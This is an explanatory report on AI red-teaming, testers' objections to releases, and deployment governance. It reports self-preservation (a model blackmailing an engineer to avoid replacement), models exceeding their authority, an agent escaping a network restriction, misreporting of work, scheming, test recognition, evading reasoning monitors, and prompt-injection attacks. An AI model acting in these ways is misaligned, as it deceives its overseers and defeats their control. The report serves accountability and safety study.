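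The duty is also harder for some testers to carry out than for others. Gillespie and colleagues at Microsoft Research point out that employees on a developer's own red team may be unable to refuse a task. Company norms or a non-disclosure agreement may keep them from raising a concern in public, and they may have little legal or ethical training. The researchers didn't survey red-teamers, so they can't say how common such restrictions are. An external firm can turn down a contract more easily than an employee can refuse an assignment, but it may have signed a confidentiality agreement too.

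A code that requires employees to speak up works only if someone inside the organisation will listen. Otherwise, employees must choose between silence and a public disclosure that could end their careers.

### Who answers for the result

The head of the benefits office has to explain her decision to the city council, and the council has to answer to voters, but the security firm doesn't have to answer to either. If she cancels the assistant on the firm's advice and fraud then rises, the firm will already be working for another client. Its staff may have opinions about welfare, but nobody elected them to decide how many honest claimants should suffer so that the city can stop improper payments.

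Advocates of a wider role reply that they want testers to have an advisory role, not a veto. Zenko says that red teams "are never determinative" because they help leaders think through a problem, and the leaders decide. Gerber gives a similar answer to commanders who see a red team as sabotage. She argues that the team supports the person who has to give an order by testing the logic of the plan first.

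Advice can nevertheless have more influence than its formal status suggests. Suppose the firm writes "do not deploy." The head of the office knows that if she deploys the system anyway and a family loses its home, journalists will quote those words, so she may treat the advice as a veto to protect herself. If the firm writes that the deployment is justified, she can blame the firm when something goes wrong. In either case, some of her responsibility moves to the firm, although the council can dismiss only her.

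This is a good reason for testers to avoid verdicts, but a weaker reason to keep them from stating consequences or asking questions. The firm can report that the assistant may wrongly suspend about 200 payments a month, and ask how quickly the office could restore them, without claiming any authority over welfare policy. The head of the office is still responsible for the decision, and she would find it harder to claim later that nobody had told her about the risk.

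### Milder testers and thinner tests

Clients may also avoid testers who question their plans. Suppose five firms can test the assistant, and one insists on saying whether the office should use it. A head of office who has already signed the supplier's contract has good reason to hire one of the other four. The outspoken firm then loses the work, and the claimants never benefit from its opinion.

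An extract from Zenko's book in WBUR's *Succeeding By 'Thinking Like The Enemy'* (2015) gives an extreme example of what can happen when reviewers depend on the programme they review. It describes the interrogation programme that the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) ran after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The CIA relied on assessments by the staff who managed the programme and by contractors with a financial interest in continuing it, and both groups judged it effective and necessary. The only external analysis came from two reviewers, one of whom admitted to lacking the expertise for the job, while the other said he lacked the information. Senior officials never ordered the independent review that the national security adviser and a Senate committee had requested.

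Testers also face pressure over ordinary security findings, but these are harder to soften. If a testing firm's email got the system to release a payment, anyone can resend it and see what happens. A judgment that a deployment is unjustified can't be proved this way, so a firm that wants more work can change "unjustified" to "challenging" without writing anything false. Having testers judge deployments would therefore add the kind of opinion most exposed to commercial pressure.

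This objection is much weaker if every firm has to answer the same questions. The head of the office then can't avoid the questions by choosing a milder firm, although she can still choose one she expects to answer mildly. It would help more if the council selected and paid the testers.

The technical work could suffer as well. Suppose the firm can submit 300 forged documents in 20 days. If it spends five of those days assessing whether the system should be deployed, it may have time for only 225. If none gets through, the upper bound on the success rate would be about 1.3% instead of 1%, which would rarely change a decision. The loss would be more serious if the firm had planned to spend those five days on a new kind of attack, because it might then miss a flaw that exposes every claimant's records, and discussing welfare policy would not make up for that.

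A disputed opinion can also discredit the rest of a report. If the firm says that software shouldn't suspend payments, and the head of the office thinks this is politics, she may take the firm's warning about hidden instructions less seriously. Some security specialists already deny that work on ethics is red teaming, and the researchers at Scale AI want testers to concentrate on clear specifications and realistic threats. Majumdar and colleagues would give the wider questions to different people, which partly solves the problem. The firm's attackers could keep their 20 days while a caseworker and a lawyer wrote a separate report, though the client would have to pay for both.

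Even advocates of broad red-teaming want organisations to use it sparingly. *Red Team*, Cancian's (2017) review of Zenko's book, lists six principles that Zenko draws from his interviews, including to red-team just enough and no more. In 2025, Zenko wrote that organisations should reserve red-teaming for their most novel, complex and consequential decisions. Deciding whether to let software stop people's income would qualify, but deciding whether to launch a chatbot that gives the office's opening hours would probably not.

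### Between capture and irrelevance

Testers who are allowed to challenge a plan may still fail to influence it. The Defense Science Board lists two opposite ways this happens. The organisation can "capture" a red team, so that the team starts to look for what its sponsor wants to hear. Or the team can be so far from the decision-makers that it becomes just another outside critic.

Zenko found the same problem in his interviews. Employees gradually adopt their bosses' preferences and stop noticing what an outsider would question. A firm that has tested the benefits office's systems for ten years could do the same, even though its staff work elsewhere. A Marine Corps red-teamer described the opposite problem, comparing his group to children at a separate table, in another building, whom nobody really listened to. Zenko calls the right position between the two "a very delicate balance" in The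 Parallax's *Why cybersecurity’s future may be in the hands of the devil’s advocate*.

Testers who stick to technical flaws can still have little influence, as happened to the red team of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA set it up after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988 to smuggle objects past airport security. According to Zenko, the team got in everywhere it tried, with simple methods, and reported this to the officials responsible, who did little. The FAA could send an airline a letter or impose a small fine, which arbitration then reduced to almost nothing. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the team's leader, Bogdan Dzakovic, became a whistleblower, and a federal office that investigates such complaints agreed with him. Zenko doesn't claim that acting on the findings would have prevented the attacks.

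Israel's devil's advocates had a much wider job, and their superiors apparently disregarded them too. The Times of Israel's *Head of IDF Devil’s Advocate Unit tried repeatedly in September to warn* relays a television report about the weeks before Hamas attacked on 7 October 2023. The head of the unit warned four times that Hamas could soon start a confrontation, twice in notes to senior decision-makers and twice in meetings. The report quotes a letter he wrote after the attack, so it gives his side. His superiors may have had an ordinary reason to discount him, since a unit whose job is to contradict will often be wrong. A security firm that objected to every deployment would also struggle to be believed when it found one that was really dangerous.

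The Defense Science Board's best example of success is a US Navy programme that has looked for weaknesses in missile submarines since the early 1970s. Its testers had steady funding, detailed access and the freedom to criticise. They also answered to a senior official outside the submarine programme who could order changes. Their work was technical, like the FAA team's, but they had a much better reporting line. Judging by these examples, whether anyone acts on testers' findings depends more on who receives the report than on how much the testers are allowed to examine.

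Gerber adds that whoever receives a red team's findings should have to respond to them. Planners at Central Command acknowledged her team's alternatives but struggled to use them because no procedure required planners to present them to a decision-maker. She would require planners to record why they set aside a red team's finding. A 2015 directive already requires US intelligence analysts to do this for credible alternatives.

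### Giving the question to the public

Some critics of red-teaming want more people to ask whether a system should be deployed, but doubt that red teams should answer that question. A week after the public contest at DEF CON, Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf (2023) responded to it in *Can We Red Team Our Way to AI Accountability?* They wrote that red-teaming can find flaws in an existing plan but can't replace the plan. They thought it could contribute to only one of the White House's five principles for AI, safe and effective systems, and couldn't provide the others, which included privacy, protection from discrimination and access to a human alternative. They wanted companies and policymakers to involve diverse members of the public throughout development, including in deciding whether a technology is "needed or desirable in the first place".

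Friedler, Singh and colleagues use the same contest to explain what red-teaming does well. More than 2,200 people took part in 50-minute sessions. One challenge was to make a model reveal a hidden credit card number, and more than a thousand entries succeeded. Everyone could agree on what counted as success, unlike in a test of fairness. Friedler and colleagues therefore recommend combining red-teaming with external audits, public consultation and impact assessments, which are structured studies of how a system would affect people. In their brief, they don't ask whether a given system is needed, but people could raise that question through these other methods.

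This position answers the objection about mandate well. Claimants have a stake in the benefits assistant that the security firm lacks, and a public consultation gives the council something no expert report can. The position also spares testers a judgement that many are not trained to make.

But the division of labour is less firm than it first appears. Singh, Blili-Hamelin and Metcalf also worked on the 2025 interview study, in which Singh and colleagues conclude that red-teaming itself must include thinking critically about the organisation that builds a model and the society that will use it. This brings the three closer to Majumdar and colleagues, though the three still want the public to have a much larger part.

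Public consultation, like a penetration test, can leave out the question of whether to deploy a system at all. *Slurry-as-a-Service* (2026), a sequel to the mulching satire, presents a language model that adapts to the values of each society. Some societies would rather mulch infants and others the elderly, so the developers promise to serve the full range of preferences. Their consultation doesn't ask whether anyone should be mulched. Similarly, the benefits office could decide that software will suspend payments, and then ask claimants only how many days they would like for an appeal.

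The office might also consult nobody. The security firm would then be the only outsider to read the plans before the assistant went into use, and if the firm left the question to the public, nobody would ask it. The firm could still report that it had found no impact assessment and no record that anyone had consulted claimants. That would take little time and require no opinion on welfare policy. A head of office determined to go ahead could ignore the finding or order a quick assessment to fill the gap.

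## What has happened when testers or reviewers objected to a release?

Testers objected to early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-4 before either model's public release. In September 2026 OpenAI shelved the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of its own test results. In each case the company then released a later version or a successor. All three objections concerned how the model behaved or what it would agree to do. A developer can try to change those things, so none of the objections settled whether the model should be deployed.

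### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Anthropic hired Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI models, to examine an early version of Claude Opus 4 for its tendency and ability to commit sabotage. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2025), the safety report published with the model that May, the company wanted to reduce the risk of blind spots in its own assessment. Apollo found that this version deceived people and schemed against its developers more readily than any other model it had studied. It advised Anthropic not to deploy that version publicly or internally.

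Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe by scheming, so it based its advice on how often the model schemed rather than on how much damage it could do. Apollo could only advise, while Anthropic's officers decided whether to release the model and with which safeguards.

Anthropic replied that it had seen much the same behaviour in its own tests. It said most of the behaviour occurred because the early version was too willing to follow harmful instructions in the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model before users interact with it. Anthropic had accidentally left a relevant dataset out of training. It put the dataset back, made other changes, and concluded that it had largely dealt with the problem.

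The company also questioned how realistic the tests were. In most of its prompts, Apollo told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost", and the scenarios featured companies with names like "SocialMedia Co." This is a fair reason to doubt that the model would scheme as often in ordinary use, but a weaker reason to dismiss the comparison with earlier models. Anthropic itself called the increase since Claude Sonnet 3.7 "highly concerning".

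Anthropic technically followed the advice, because it never released the version that Apollo had tested. But Anthropic had also found the problem and would probably have retrained the model anyway, so it's hard to say what difference Apollo made.

Anthropic's response was weakest after the repair, because it had no results from Apollo's tests on the final model. It believed, mainly from similar scenarios of its own, that the final model would behave roughly like other models already in use. Yet the company generally repeated its own tests for catastrophic risks on each version of the model, including the release candidates. Apollo's tests should have been repeated too, particularly as Anthropic didn't think the fault it had repaired explained everything Apollo had found.

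One of Anthropic's own results also fits poorly with its reassurance. In a fictional scenario, the final model learned from emails that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. It tried to blackmail the engineer in 84% of runs, even when the emails said the replacement shared its values. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that the model could only choose between blackmail and accepting its replacement, so the 84% figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a real office. But earlier models attempted blackmail less often, so the final model was worse on at least one related test.

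A second round of Apollo's tests might not have shown whether the fault was repaired either. Anthropic observed that the final model sometimes wrote in its private reasoning that it was probably undergoing a safety test. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, a good result could mean that the developer repaired the fault or that the model recognised the test. Testers would have to make their scenarios more realistic to tell the two apart.

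The head of the benefits office could end up in a similar position. Suppose the security firm advises against an early version of the assistant because it obeys instructions hidden in landlords' letters. The supplier then retrains it and reports that its own tests no longer find the problem. She would have only the supplier's word that the new version is fixed, because the firm tested only the earlier one. She could avoid this by paying the firm to repeat the tests behind its objection, which should take less time than the first round because the test documents already exist.

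Other testers had a clearer effect on how Anthropic released Claude Opus 4. Several external red-teaming partners told the company that the model performed qualitatively differently from any they had tested before, and experts who tested it for biological risks saw more concerning behaviour. Because Anthropic could not rule out that the model had crossed its threshold for helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, it released the model with stricter guardrails than its predecessor's. These guardrails blocked every harmful answer when Anthropic's staff reran the biology prompts.

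Anthropic's policy already linked stricter guardrails to a finding about weapons, so nobody needed to recommend them. The policy required tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomous capabilities. Anthropic was running the wider assessment of deception and sabotage for the first time, as a pilot, so Apollo's finding had no agreed consequence. This may explain why the weapons findings changed the terms of the release while Apollo's led to retraining and a written reply, though one release isn't enough to establish that.

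### A GPT-4 tester goes to the board

Nathan Labenz, an entrepreneur and host of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, joined OpenAI's red team for GPT-4 in 2022. By his account, the model he first tested would do anything he asked, from diagnosing a skin condition to planning a terrorist attack. OpenAI later showed the testers a "safety" version, which he found almost the same. He objected to the guardrails, and he had used the model enough to have an informed opinion about them.

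Labenz had no power over the release. He asked people he trusted what to do, and nearly all of them told him to approach OpenAI's board before he considered going outside the company. He spoke to one board member and urged the board to try the model. His essay *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* describes a board that was unaware of GPT-4's jailbreaks and had not tried the model before its early release. He was in contact with only one member, however, so his evidence about the others is indirect.

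OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Labenz told his story that November, in the week after the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who soon returned to his job. The careers non-profit 80,000 Hours then broadcast the story to a wider audience on its podcast. Labenz does not think his conversation with the board member caused the dismissal.

Labenz later came to think that OpenAI had made extensive efforts to deal with his concerns, and that its leaders were among the most thoughtful in the industry, according to Wiblin and Harris (2023) in *Nathan Labenz on the final push for AGI*. So his first impression was at least incomplete. Testers who see an early model may not know what guardrails the developer plans to add, and can mistake unfinished work for neglect. A developer can prevent some of these false alarms by telling testers what it still intends to do and letting them test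 the result.

Although Labenz later changed his mind, he had good reason to alert someone senior, because he had seen a "safety" version that would still help plan an attack. The conversation could have been short if the board member had been following the tests.

Testers of the same model didn't all have the same impression of it. One told the Financial Times (2023) that GPT-4 "would really push back" when they tried hard to get it to recommend conversion therapy, even when they pretended to be religious. AISI found that guardrails that fail on one subject can hold on another, so neither tester's experience would be enough to judge the whole model.

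Two other members of the GPT-4 red team spoke publicly soon after the release. Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) reports that one of them, Aviv Ovadya of Harvard University, thought the model could have an enormous effect on public institutions. His call for better tests was a criticism of the scope OpenAI had chosen, not a demand to withdraw the model.

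Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, was worried about ChatGPT's new plug-ins, which let the chatbot book and order things for people through companies such as Expedia and Instacart. He told the Financial Times that plug-ins risked a world in which humans were "out of the loop", and asked what would happen if a chatbot could get into someone's bank account. His concern comes closest to the deployment question because it was about what people should let the model do, however well it refused bad requests. But he raised it after OpenAI had launched the feature.

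Plug-ins also show how a product can change after it is tested. A red team may examine a model that only writes text, and the developer may later connect the same model to shops and banks. At the benefits office, the firm might approve the security of an assistant that flags documents, and a year later the office might give it the power to suspend payments. The firm's report would still be accurate about the earlier deployment, but it would not cover the new power.

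### OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 and use it in ChatGPT and its coding agent, Codex, but said on 28 September that it had shelved the model. It had tested the model's safety and alignment (how closely a system acts on people's intentions). *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model behaved more deceptively than its predecessor and sometimes gave a false account of what it had done. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* adds that the model carried on with tasks without asking permission and used external tools when this was unsafe. Both articles rely on the Wall Street Journal's report, so neither independently confirms the other.

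Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority and reporting on its work. Jain also said that earlier models tended to give up on difficult tasks and that GPT-6.1 Astra did so less, but that a model that keeps going is more likely to go further than its user wanted. The benefits office would face the same trade-off if it told its assistant to settle as many claims as possible without involving a caseworker.

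In this case the objection came from inside the company, which acted on it. That is encouraging, but OpenAI had other reasons to hold the model back. Customers don't want an agent that exceeds its instructions and then misreports what it did, so the fault would have harmed the product as well as its users. The company was also under scrutiny over recent incidents involving its agents. The decision is therefore weak evidence of how a developer would act if its testers objected to something customers liked.

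The delay was short. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. That was seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 and about two and a half to seven weeks after GPT-6.1 would have come out. A few weeks can still matter to a company competing so closely with Anthropic, which was then days away from its stock market debut.

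GPT-6.1 was held back partly because it gave misleading reports of its work, and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, still had this fault to some degree. According to OpenAI's safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed much like GPT-6 Astra, the version already on sale, on most alignment tests. However, it was more likely to leave out obstacles it knew about when it reported on its work. To judge how much OpenAI had improved this behaviour, an outsider would need scores for GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 Astra on the same tests. Judging whether the improvement was enough would also require a stated limit, and Jain's "bar" is not a number that anyone outside the company can check.

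OpenAI also reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra, and was better in some tests at evading monitoring of its written reasoning. thezvi expects tests to become more misleading over time, and concludes that a model with the same scores as its predecessor is probably less safe. He is guessing about the size of the effect, but the same problem would have complicated a second round of Apollo's tests.

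Holding back a release does not prevent harm that happens before it. Mint describes an incident on 20 September in which an OpenAI agent, meant to run offline during a training run, got around a network restriction and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later. The agent was not GPT-6.1 Astra. A tester who objected only to a model's public release would have had no influence on its training.

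OpenAI responded by pausing training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. It later cut off their internet access and resumed training, according to Bloomberg. Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4 was better on this point because it covered use inside the company as well as release.

### Objections that leave no record

These cases can't show how often developers listen to testers, because someone chose to make each one public. Anthropic printed Apollo's advice in its own safety report, Labenz used his podcast, and Jain spoke to a newspaper. Fortune (2025) contrasted Anthropic's full report on Claude Opus 4 with the practice of Google and OpenAI, which had recently drawn criticism for publishing such reports late or not at all. If a tester had given either company the same advice Apollo gave Anthropic in those months, the public might never have heard about it.

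The missing cases could make developers look worse than they are. Suppose testers object to 100 releases, and developers act on 70 of the objections and overrule 30. A model that a company quietly repairs or drops rarely makes the news, so perhaps only two of the 70 become public. If frustrated testers reveal six of the 30, the public record contains eight cases, including six in which the developer overruled the testers. A reader would conclude that developers overrule three quarters of objections, when the true share is 30%.

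Public cases could just as easily make developers look more responsive than they are, and nobody knows whether this bias is larger than the opposite one. Confidentiality agreements may keep frustrated testers silent, while a developer gains from announcing that it held back a model for safety. If developers acted on 70 of 100 objections, but the public learned of seven of those 70 and only one of the other 30, developers would appear to have acted on seven of every eight objections.

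A tester who objects to a release but expects the developer to go ahead anyway may describe a fault in mild language and give no advice about the release. A count of formal objections would miss such cases, even if every developer published all the advice it received.

The published cases still show that a developer can publish advice against its own model, that a tester can reach a board member without any formal right to do so, and that a company can shelve a model weeks before its planned launch. But they all concern companies releasing models they built themselves. The head of the benefits office can learn less from them about a system that an organisation has bought, or about testers who think that software shouldn't do the job at all.

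| | Claude Opus 4, early version | GPT-4, before release | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who objected | Apollo Research, under contract to Anthropic | Nathan Labenz, a member of OpenAI's red team | OpenAI's own safety staff |
| What they examined | Tendency and ability to commit sabotage | How the model could misbehave | Safety and alignment before release |
| What they found | More deception than in any model Apollo had studied | Almost no refusals, even in a "safety" version | Actions beyond its authority and false reports of its work |
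| What power they had | Advice only | None, but he reached a board member | A voice inside the company that made the decision |
| What followed | Anthropic retrained the model and released it without results from Apollo's tests on the final version | OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, and Labenz later credited it with extensive safety work | OpenAI shelved the model and released a successor seven weeks later |

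## Who has the authority to stop a release?

Apollo could advise Anthropic against deploying an early version of Claude Opus 4, but it had no power to stop it. Most security testers are in the same position. US federal agencies make this division official by having one person test a computer system and another decide whether to accept the risk of using it.

### The assessor and the authorizing official

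The arrangement comes from *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations* (2018), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers security and privacy in all information systems, with or without AI. NIST's *Roles and Responsibilities Crosswalk* (2021) lists the framework's seven steps: prepare, categorize, select, implement, assess, authorize and monitor.

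If the benefits office followed these steps, it would first settle who is responsible for what, and how the assistant supports its work. It would then rate the harm a security failure could do as low, moderate or high, choose protective measures to match (NIST calls them controls), and put them in place. The security firm would come in at the fifth step, to check that the controls work. According to NIST's FAQ on the assess step, an independent assessor checks the controls for any system rated moderate or high. That would almost certainly include the assistant, because it can stop 40,000 payments.

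The firm would report the weaknesses it found and recommend repairs. A senior manager called the authorizing official, here the head of the office, would read the report alongside the security plan and a list of unfinished repairs. She could authorise the assistant, authorise it with conditions or an end date, or refuse. For example, she might allow it for six months, provided staff can restore any payment within a day. The firm would keep checking the controls while the assistant was in use, and she would use the results of these checks to decide whether to continue the authorisation.

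ATO Pathways, a website about federal authorisations, reproduces NIST rules that describe authorisation as a management decision in which senior officials "explicitly accept the risk". Under the security requirements that the Aerospace Corporation publishes for space systems, these officials must be federal employees and are accountable for accepting the risk. An agency that follows this rule can hire a contractor to test a system, but a federal official must still take responsibility for using it.

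There are good reasons to split the two roles. An assessor who also made the decision might play down a serious flaw to avoid cancelling a useful system, or exaggerate a small one to justify a refusal. With separate roles, the assessor can call a flaw serious and the official can still accept it, and anyone who later reads the file can see that the official knew about the flaw. The official also oversees the budget, so she can pay for a repair or decide that the system isn't worth the expense.

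However, the official depends on the information other people give her. Under an older NIST draft, the system's owner, who usually wants the system to run, compiles the file. The head of the benefits office could ask the firm to send its full report directly to her as well, so that no project manager can shorten it.

The official may also want the system too much to judge it fairly. NIST lets an organisation require several officials to decide together, and one of them can come from outside. *CA-6 Authorization*, a copy of the relevant rule, explains that additional officials make the decision more independent. The city council could require a second signature from the head of its housing department, which would have to rehouse any family evicted after a wrongful suspension.

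The biggest limitation for the deployment question is the evidence the official receives. She accepts risks to individuals as well as to the organisation, so she may consider the 200 honest claimants who would wrongly lose a payment each month. But the assessor checks security and privacy controls. If nobody chose a control that limits ordinary misreadings, the file may contain nothing about them. She would then lack the information that would give her a reason to use her authority to refuse the assistant.

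### Who recommends and who decides at OpenAI

Frontier developers also separate advice from decisions, but they keep both inside the company. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of leaders from across the company recommends the guardrails that a powerful model needs. OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees these decisions.

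When OpenAI announced the framework's 2025 revision, it said the group could recommend anything from approving a deployment to further tests or stronger protections. A model that could make existing routes to severe harm easier has "High" capability, and must have guardrails that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it is deployed. A model that could open new routes to severe harm has "Critical" capability, and needs such guardrails during development too. The group therefore advises on whether the guardrails are adequate, although "sufficiently" leaves it a lot of room for judgement. The leaders decide whether the model's benefits would justify the remaining risk.

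OpenAI's board committee appears to have the strongest power to refuse a release. OpenAI said in 2024 that the committee could delay a launch over safety concerns, as Jay Peters reported for The Verge. But the committee learns about safety tests from company leaders, whose decisions it oversees. If those leaders left an external tester's objection out of their briefing, the committee would learn of it only if a member heard about it some other way. Labenz, for example, approached a director himself.

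OpenAI's directors also have a legal reason to take safety objections seriously. When the attorneys general of California and Delaware let OpenAI restructure as a public benefit corporation, they required its directors to consider only the company's mission in decisions about safety and security. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, regards this as the most important of 20 concessions. The requirement means directors shouldn't approve an unsafe model because a delay would cost shareholders money, but they can only act on objections they hear about.

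The staff who produce the evidence have also changed. OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, in August 2026 and gave its duties to other groups, according to an AI-generated summary in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). The change doesn't show that the advisory group lost influence, because that group is a separate body. It may matter more whether the other groups have as much time for the tests as the old team did.

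### Who decides at Anthropic

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, gives the final decision to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy. Every three to six months, Anthropic's experts draft a Risk Report on the company's models. The two officers decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether to go ahead with deployment or further development.

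In a Risk Report, unlike in a penetration test report, Anthropic must explain whether it believes the benefits of deploying a model justify the risks, and if so why. The policy therefore assigns this judgement to the company rather than to testers. It covers only catastrophic risks, such as weapons that could kill on the scale of a pandemic, so a model could pass this review and still be unsuitable for a task such as reading payslips.

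The two officers can't decide alone if a major part of the case for release is that other companies' models are already dangerous and this one adds little. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that chooses some of its directors, must then both approve the report. A second check is sensible here because a company can use its competitors' behaviour to excuse almost any release. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, points out in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports also let Anthropic signal that the industry's overall risk is unacceptably high even while it proceeds.

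Outsiders may review a Risk Report too. Anthropic looks for reviewers who have no financial interest in the company and don't depend on its goodwill, and the trust must approve them. The reviewers assess whether the report contains enough information and whether its reasoning is sound, say where they disagree, and recommend ways to reduce the risk. They can publish their criticism as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

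But Anthropic must arrange a review only if the trust asks for one, or if the report covers a model that could transform AI research and the public version leaves out important information. The review may also come too late to affect the decision. Anthropic sends reviewers the report up to a week after the board and the trust receive it, and reviewers then have 30 days to comment. Their comments could arrive 37 days after the board received the report, by which time the two officers would already have made their decision. Anthropic hopes to have reviewers finish before the board looks at the report, but hasn't promised to.

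### What became of the pledges to pause

Both companies used to make firmer promises. OpenAI had said it would not release a model that posed more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that in April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework so that it could consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI could therefore reach opposite decisions from the same test result, depending on whether a competitor had already launched.

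In February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy replaced the company's promise not to train or deploy models "unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and careful ones would lose the chance to do safety research. This could well happen, but every developer can make the same argument, and none would stop if they all acted on it.

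Anthropic now commits to a delay in two situations, both involving models that could transform AI research. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models have good protections, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. Neither commitment applies in a close race with a careless competitor.

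Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks that is appropriate. In November it paused the general release of new frontier models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company also moved the start of its next model's training from November to January, and that staff used the time to fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Dario Amodei, the chief executive, said that no incident had prompted the delay.

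A company can therefore pause without a rule requiring it to, but it also chooses when to resume. Anthropic will wait longer if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January, and it decides what counts as satisfactory. Amodei recommended that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to improve future ones, while Anthropic adopted a wait of 14 days. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate".

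Anthropic's policy says third parties should probably have the final say eventually on whether a developer's argument for safety is adequate, ideally under national regulation. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei proposes legislation that would require risk assessments, tests, audits, and evaluators who work inside the companies, and would limit the pace of development.

### What the law requires

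Some existing laws and official rules require a test, some an opinion on guardrails, and some a judgement on deployment. This section describes the two California bills as introduced in 2025.

| Rule | Test | Opinion on guardrails | Judgement on deployment | Who can say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | None | None | Legislators have banned certain uses | National authorities enforce the ban |
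| EU AI Act, Article 27 | None | A description of human oversight and remedies | An assessment of the effects on people's rights | The organisation that uses the system |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Yes, usually with external evaluators | Yes | The developer proceeds only if it finds the risk acceptable | The developer, and the European Commission under the AI Act |
| US memorandum M-25-21 | Yes | Partly, through a review of risks | Yes, including expected benefits | The federal agency |
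| New York's RAISE Act | The developer explains how it tests | The developer explains its own review | None by an outsider | The developer |
| California's SB 813 | Depends on the certifying body | Yes, by the certifying body | None | The certifying body can refuse a certificate but not a release |
| California's AB 1405 | None | None | None | Nobody |

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act already prohibits some uses of AI. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, for example, in which an organisation rates people on their social behaviour and treats them badly in an unrelated context. A benefits office couldn't legally use an AI system to cut claimants' payments because of how they behaved online, even if the system were perfectly secure. A tester who recognised a banned practice could object on legal grounds, without weighing the system's harms against its benefits.

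The benefits assistant would more likely count as a high-risk system, a category that includes software public authorities use to grant or withdraw essential benefits. Article 27 requires a public body to describe whom such a system will affect, how it could harm them, how people will supervise it and what happens if something goes wrong. The body must then send the results to a regulator. This would make the head of the office consider wrongful suspensions, but she wouldn't need the regulator's approval to deploy the assistant. The duty also hadn't yet taken effect in December 2026.

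Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that accept its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of severe, large-scale risk is acceptable, and withhold or restrict a model that exceeds it. They must bring in external evaluators unless the model is no riskier than one already assessed or they can't find qualified evaluators. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate framework to show how its practices fit the code and California's law on frontier AI. It includes a step for deciding whether to accept a risk.

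The European Commission has had the power to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose AI models since August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, and require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can therefore overrule a developer's decision to release a model. But developers don't need its approval before release, and it can't recall copies of published weights from everyone who has downloaded them.

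In the US, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees federal agencies for the president, comes closest to requiring a judgment about whether an AI system should be deployed. Its memorandum M-25-21, from April 2025, applies to federal agencies but not to cities. It covers uses of AI that largely determine decisions with serious effects on people, such as decisions about government benefits. An agency must test such a system before using it and write an assessment of its purpose, expected benefits, costs and possible harms. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official accepts the risk. If the agency doesn't follow the required practices, it must stop using the system unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. This fills much of the gap in NIST's arrangement, because the official receives evidence about benefits and ordinary errors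 as well as attacks.

State laws rely more on disclosure. In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act that prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments modelled on California's law, which requires developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The act had not taken effect as of December 2026.

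California's SB 813 proposed letting state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would gain some protection from lawsuits. A body that thought a model's guardrails were too weak could withhold the certificate, but the developer could still release the model. AB 1405 proposed requiring auditors to enrol with the state and avoid certain conflicts of interest. Such rules could help testers resist pressure from clients, but they leave the scope of a test to whoever commissions it or to other laws.

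### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed a one-page agreement called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have both an internal team and an external auditor or evaluator check that the controls work, and put an independent board committee in charge of oversight. The agreement is voluntary and does not appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

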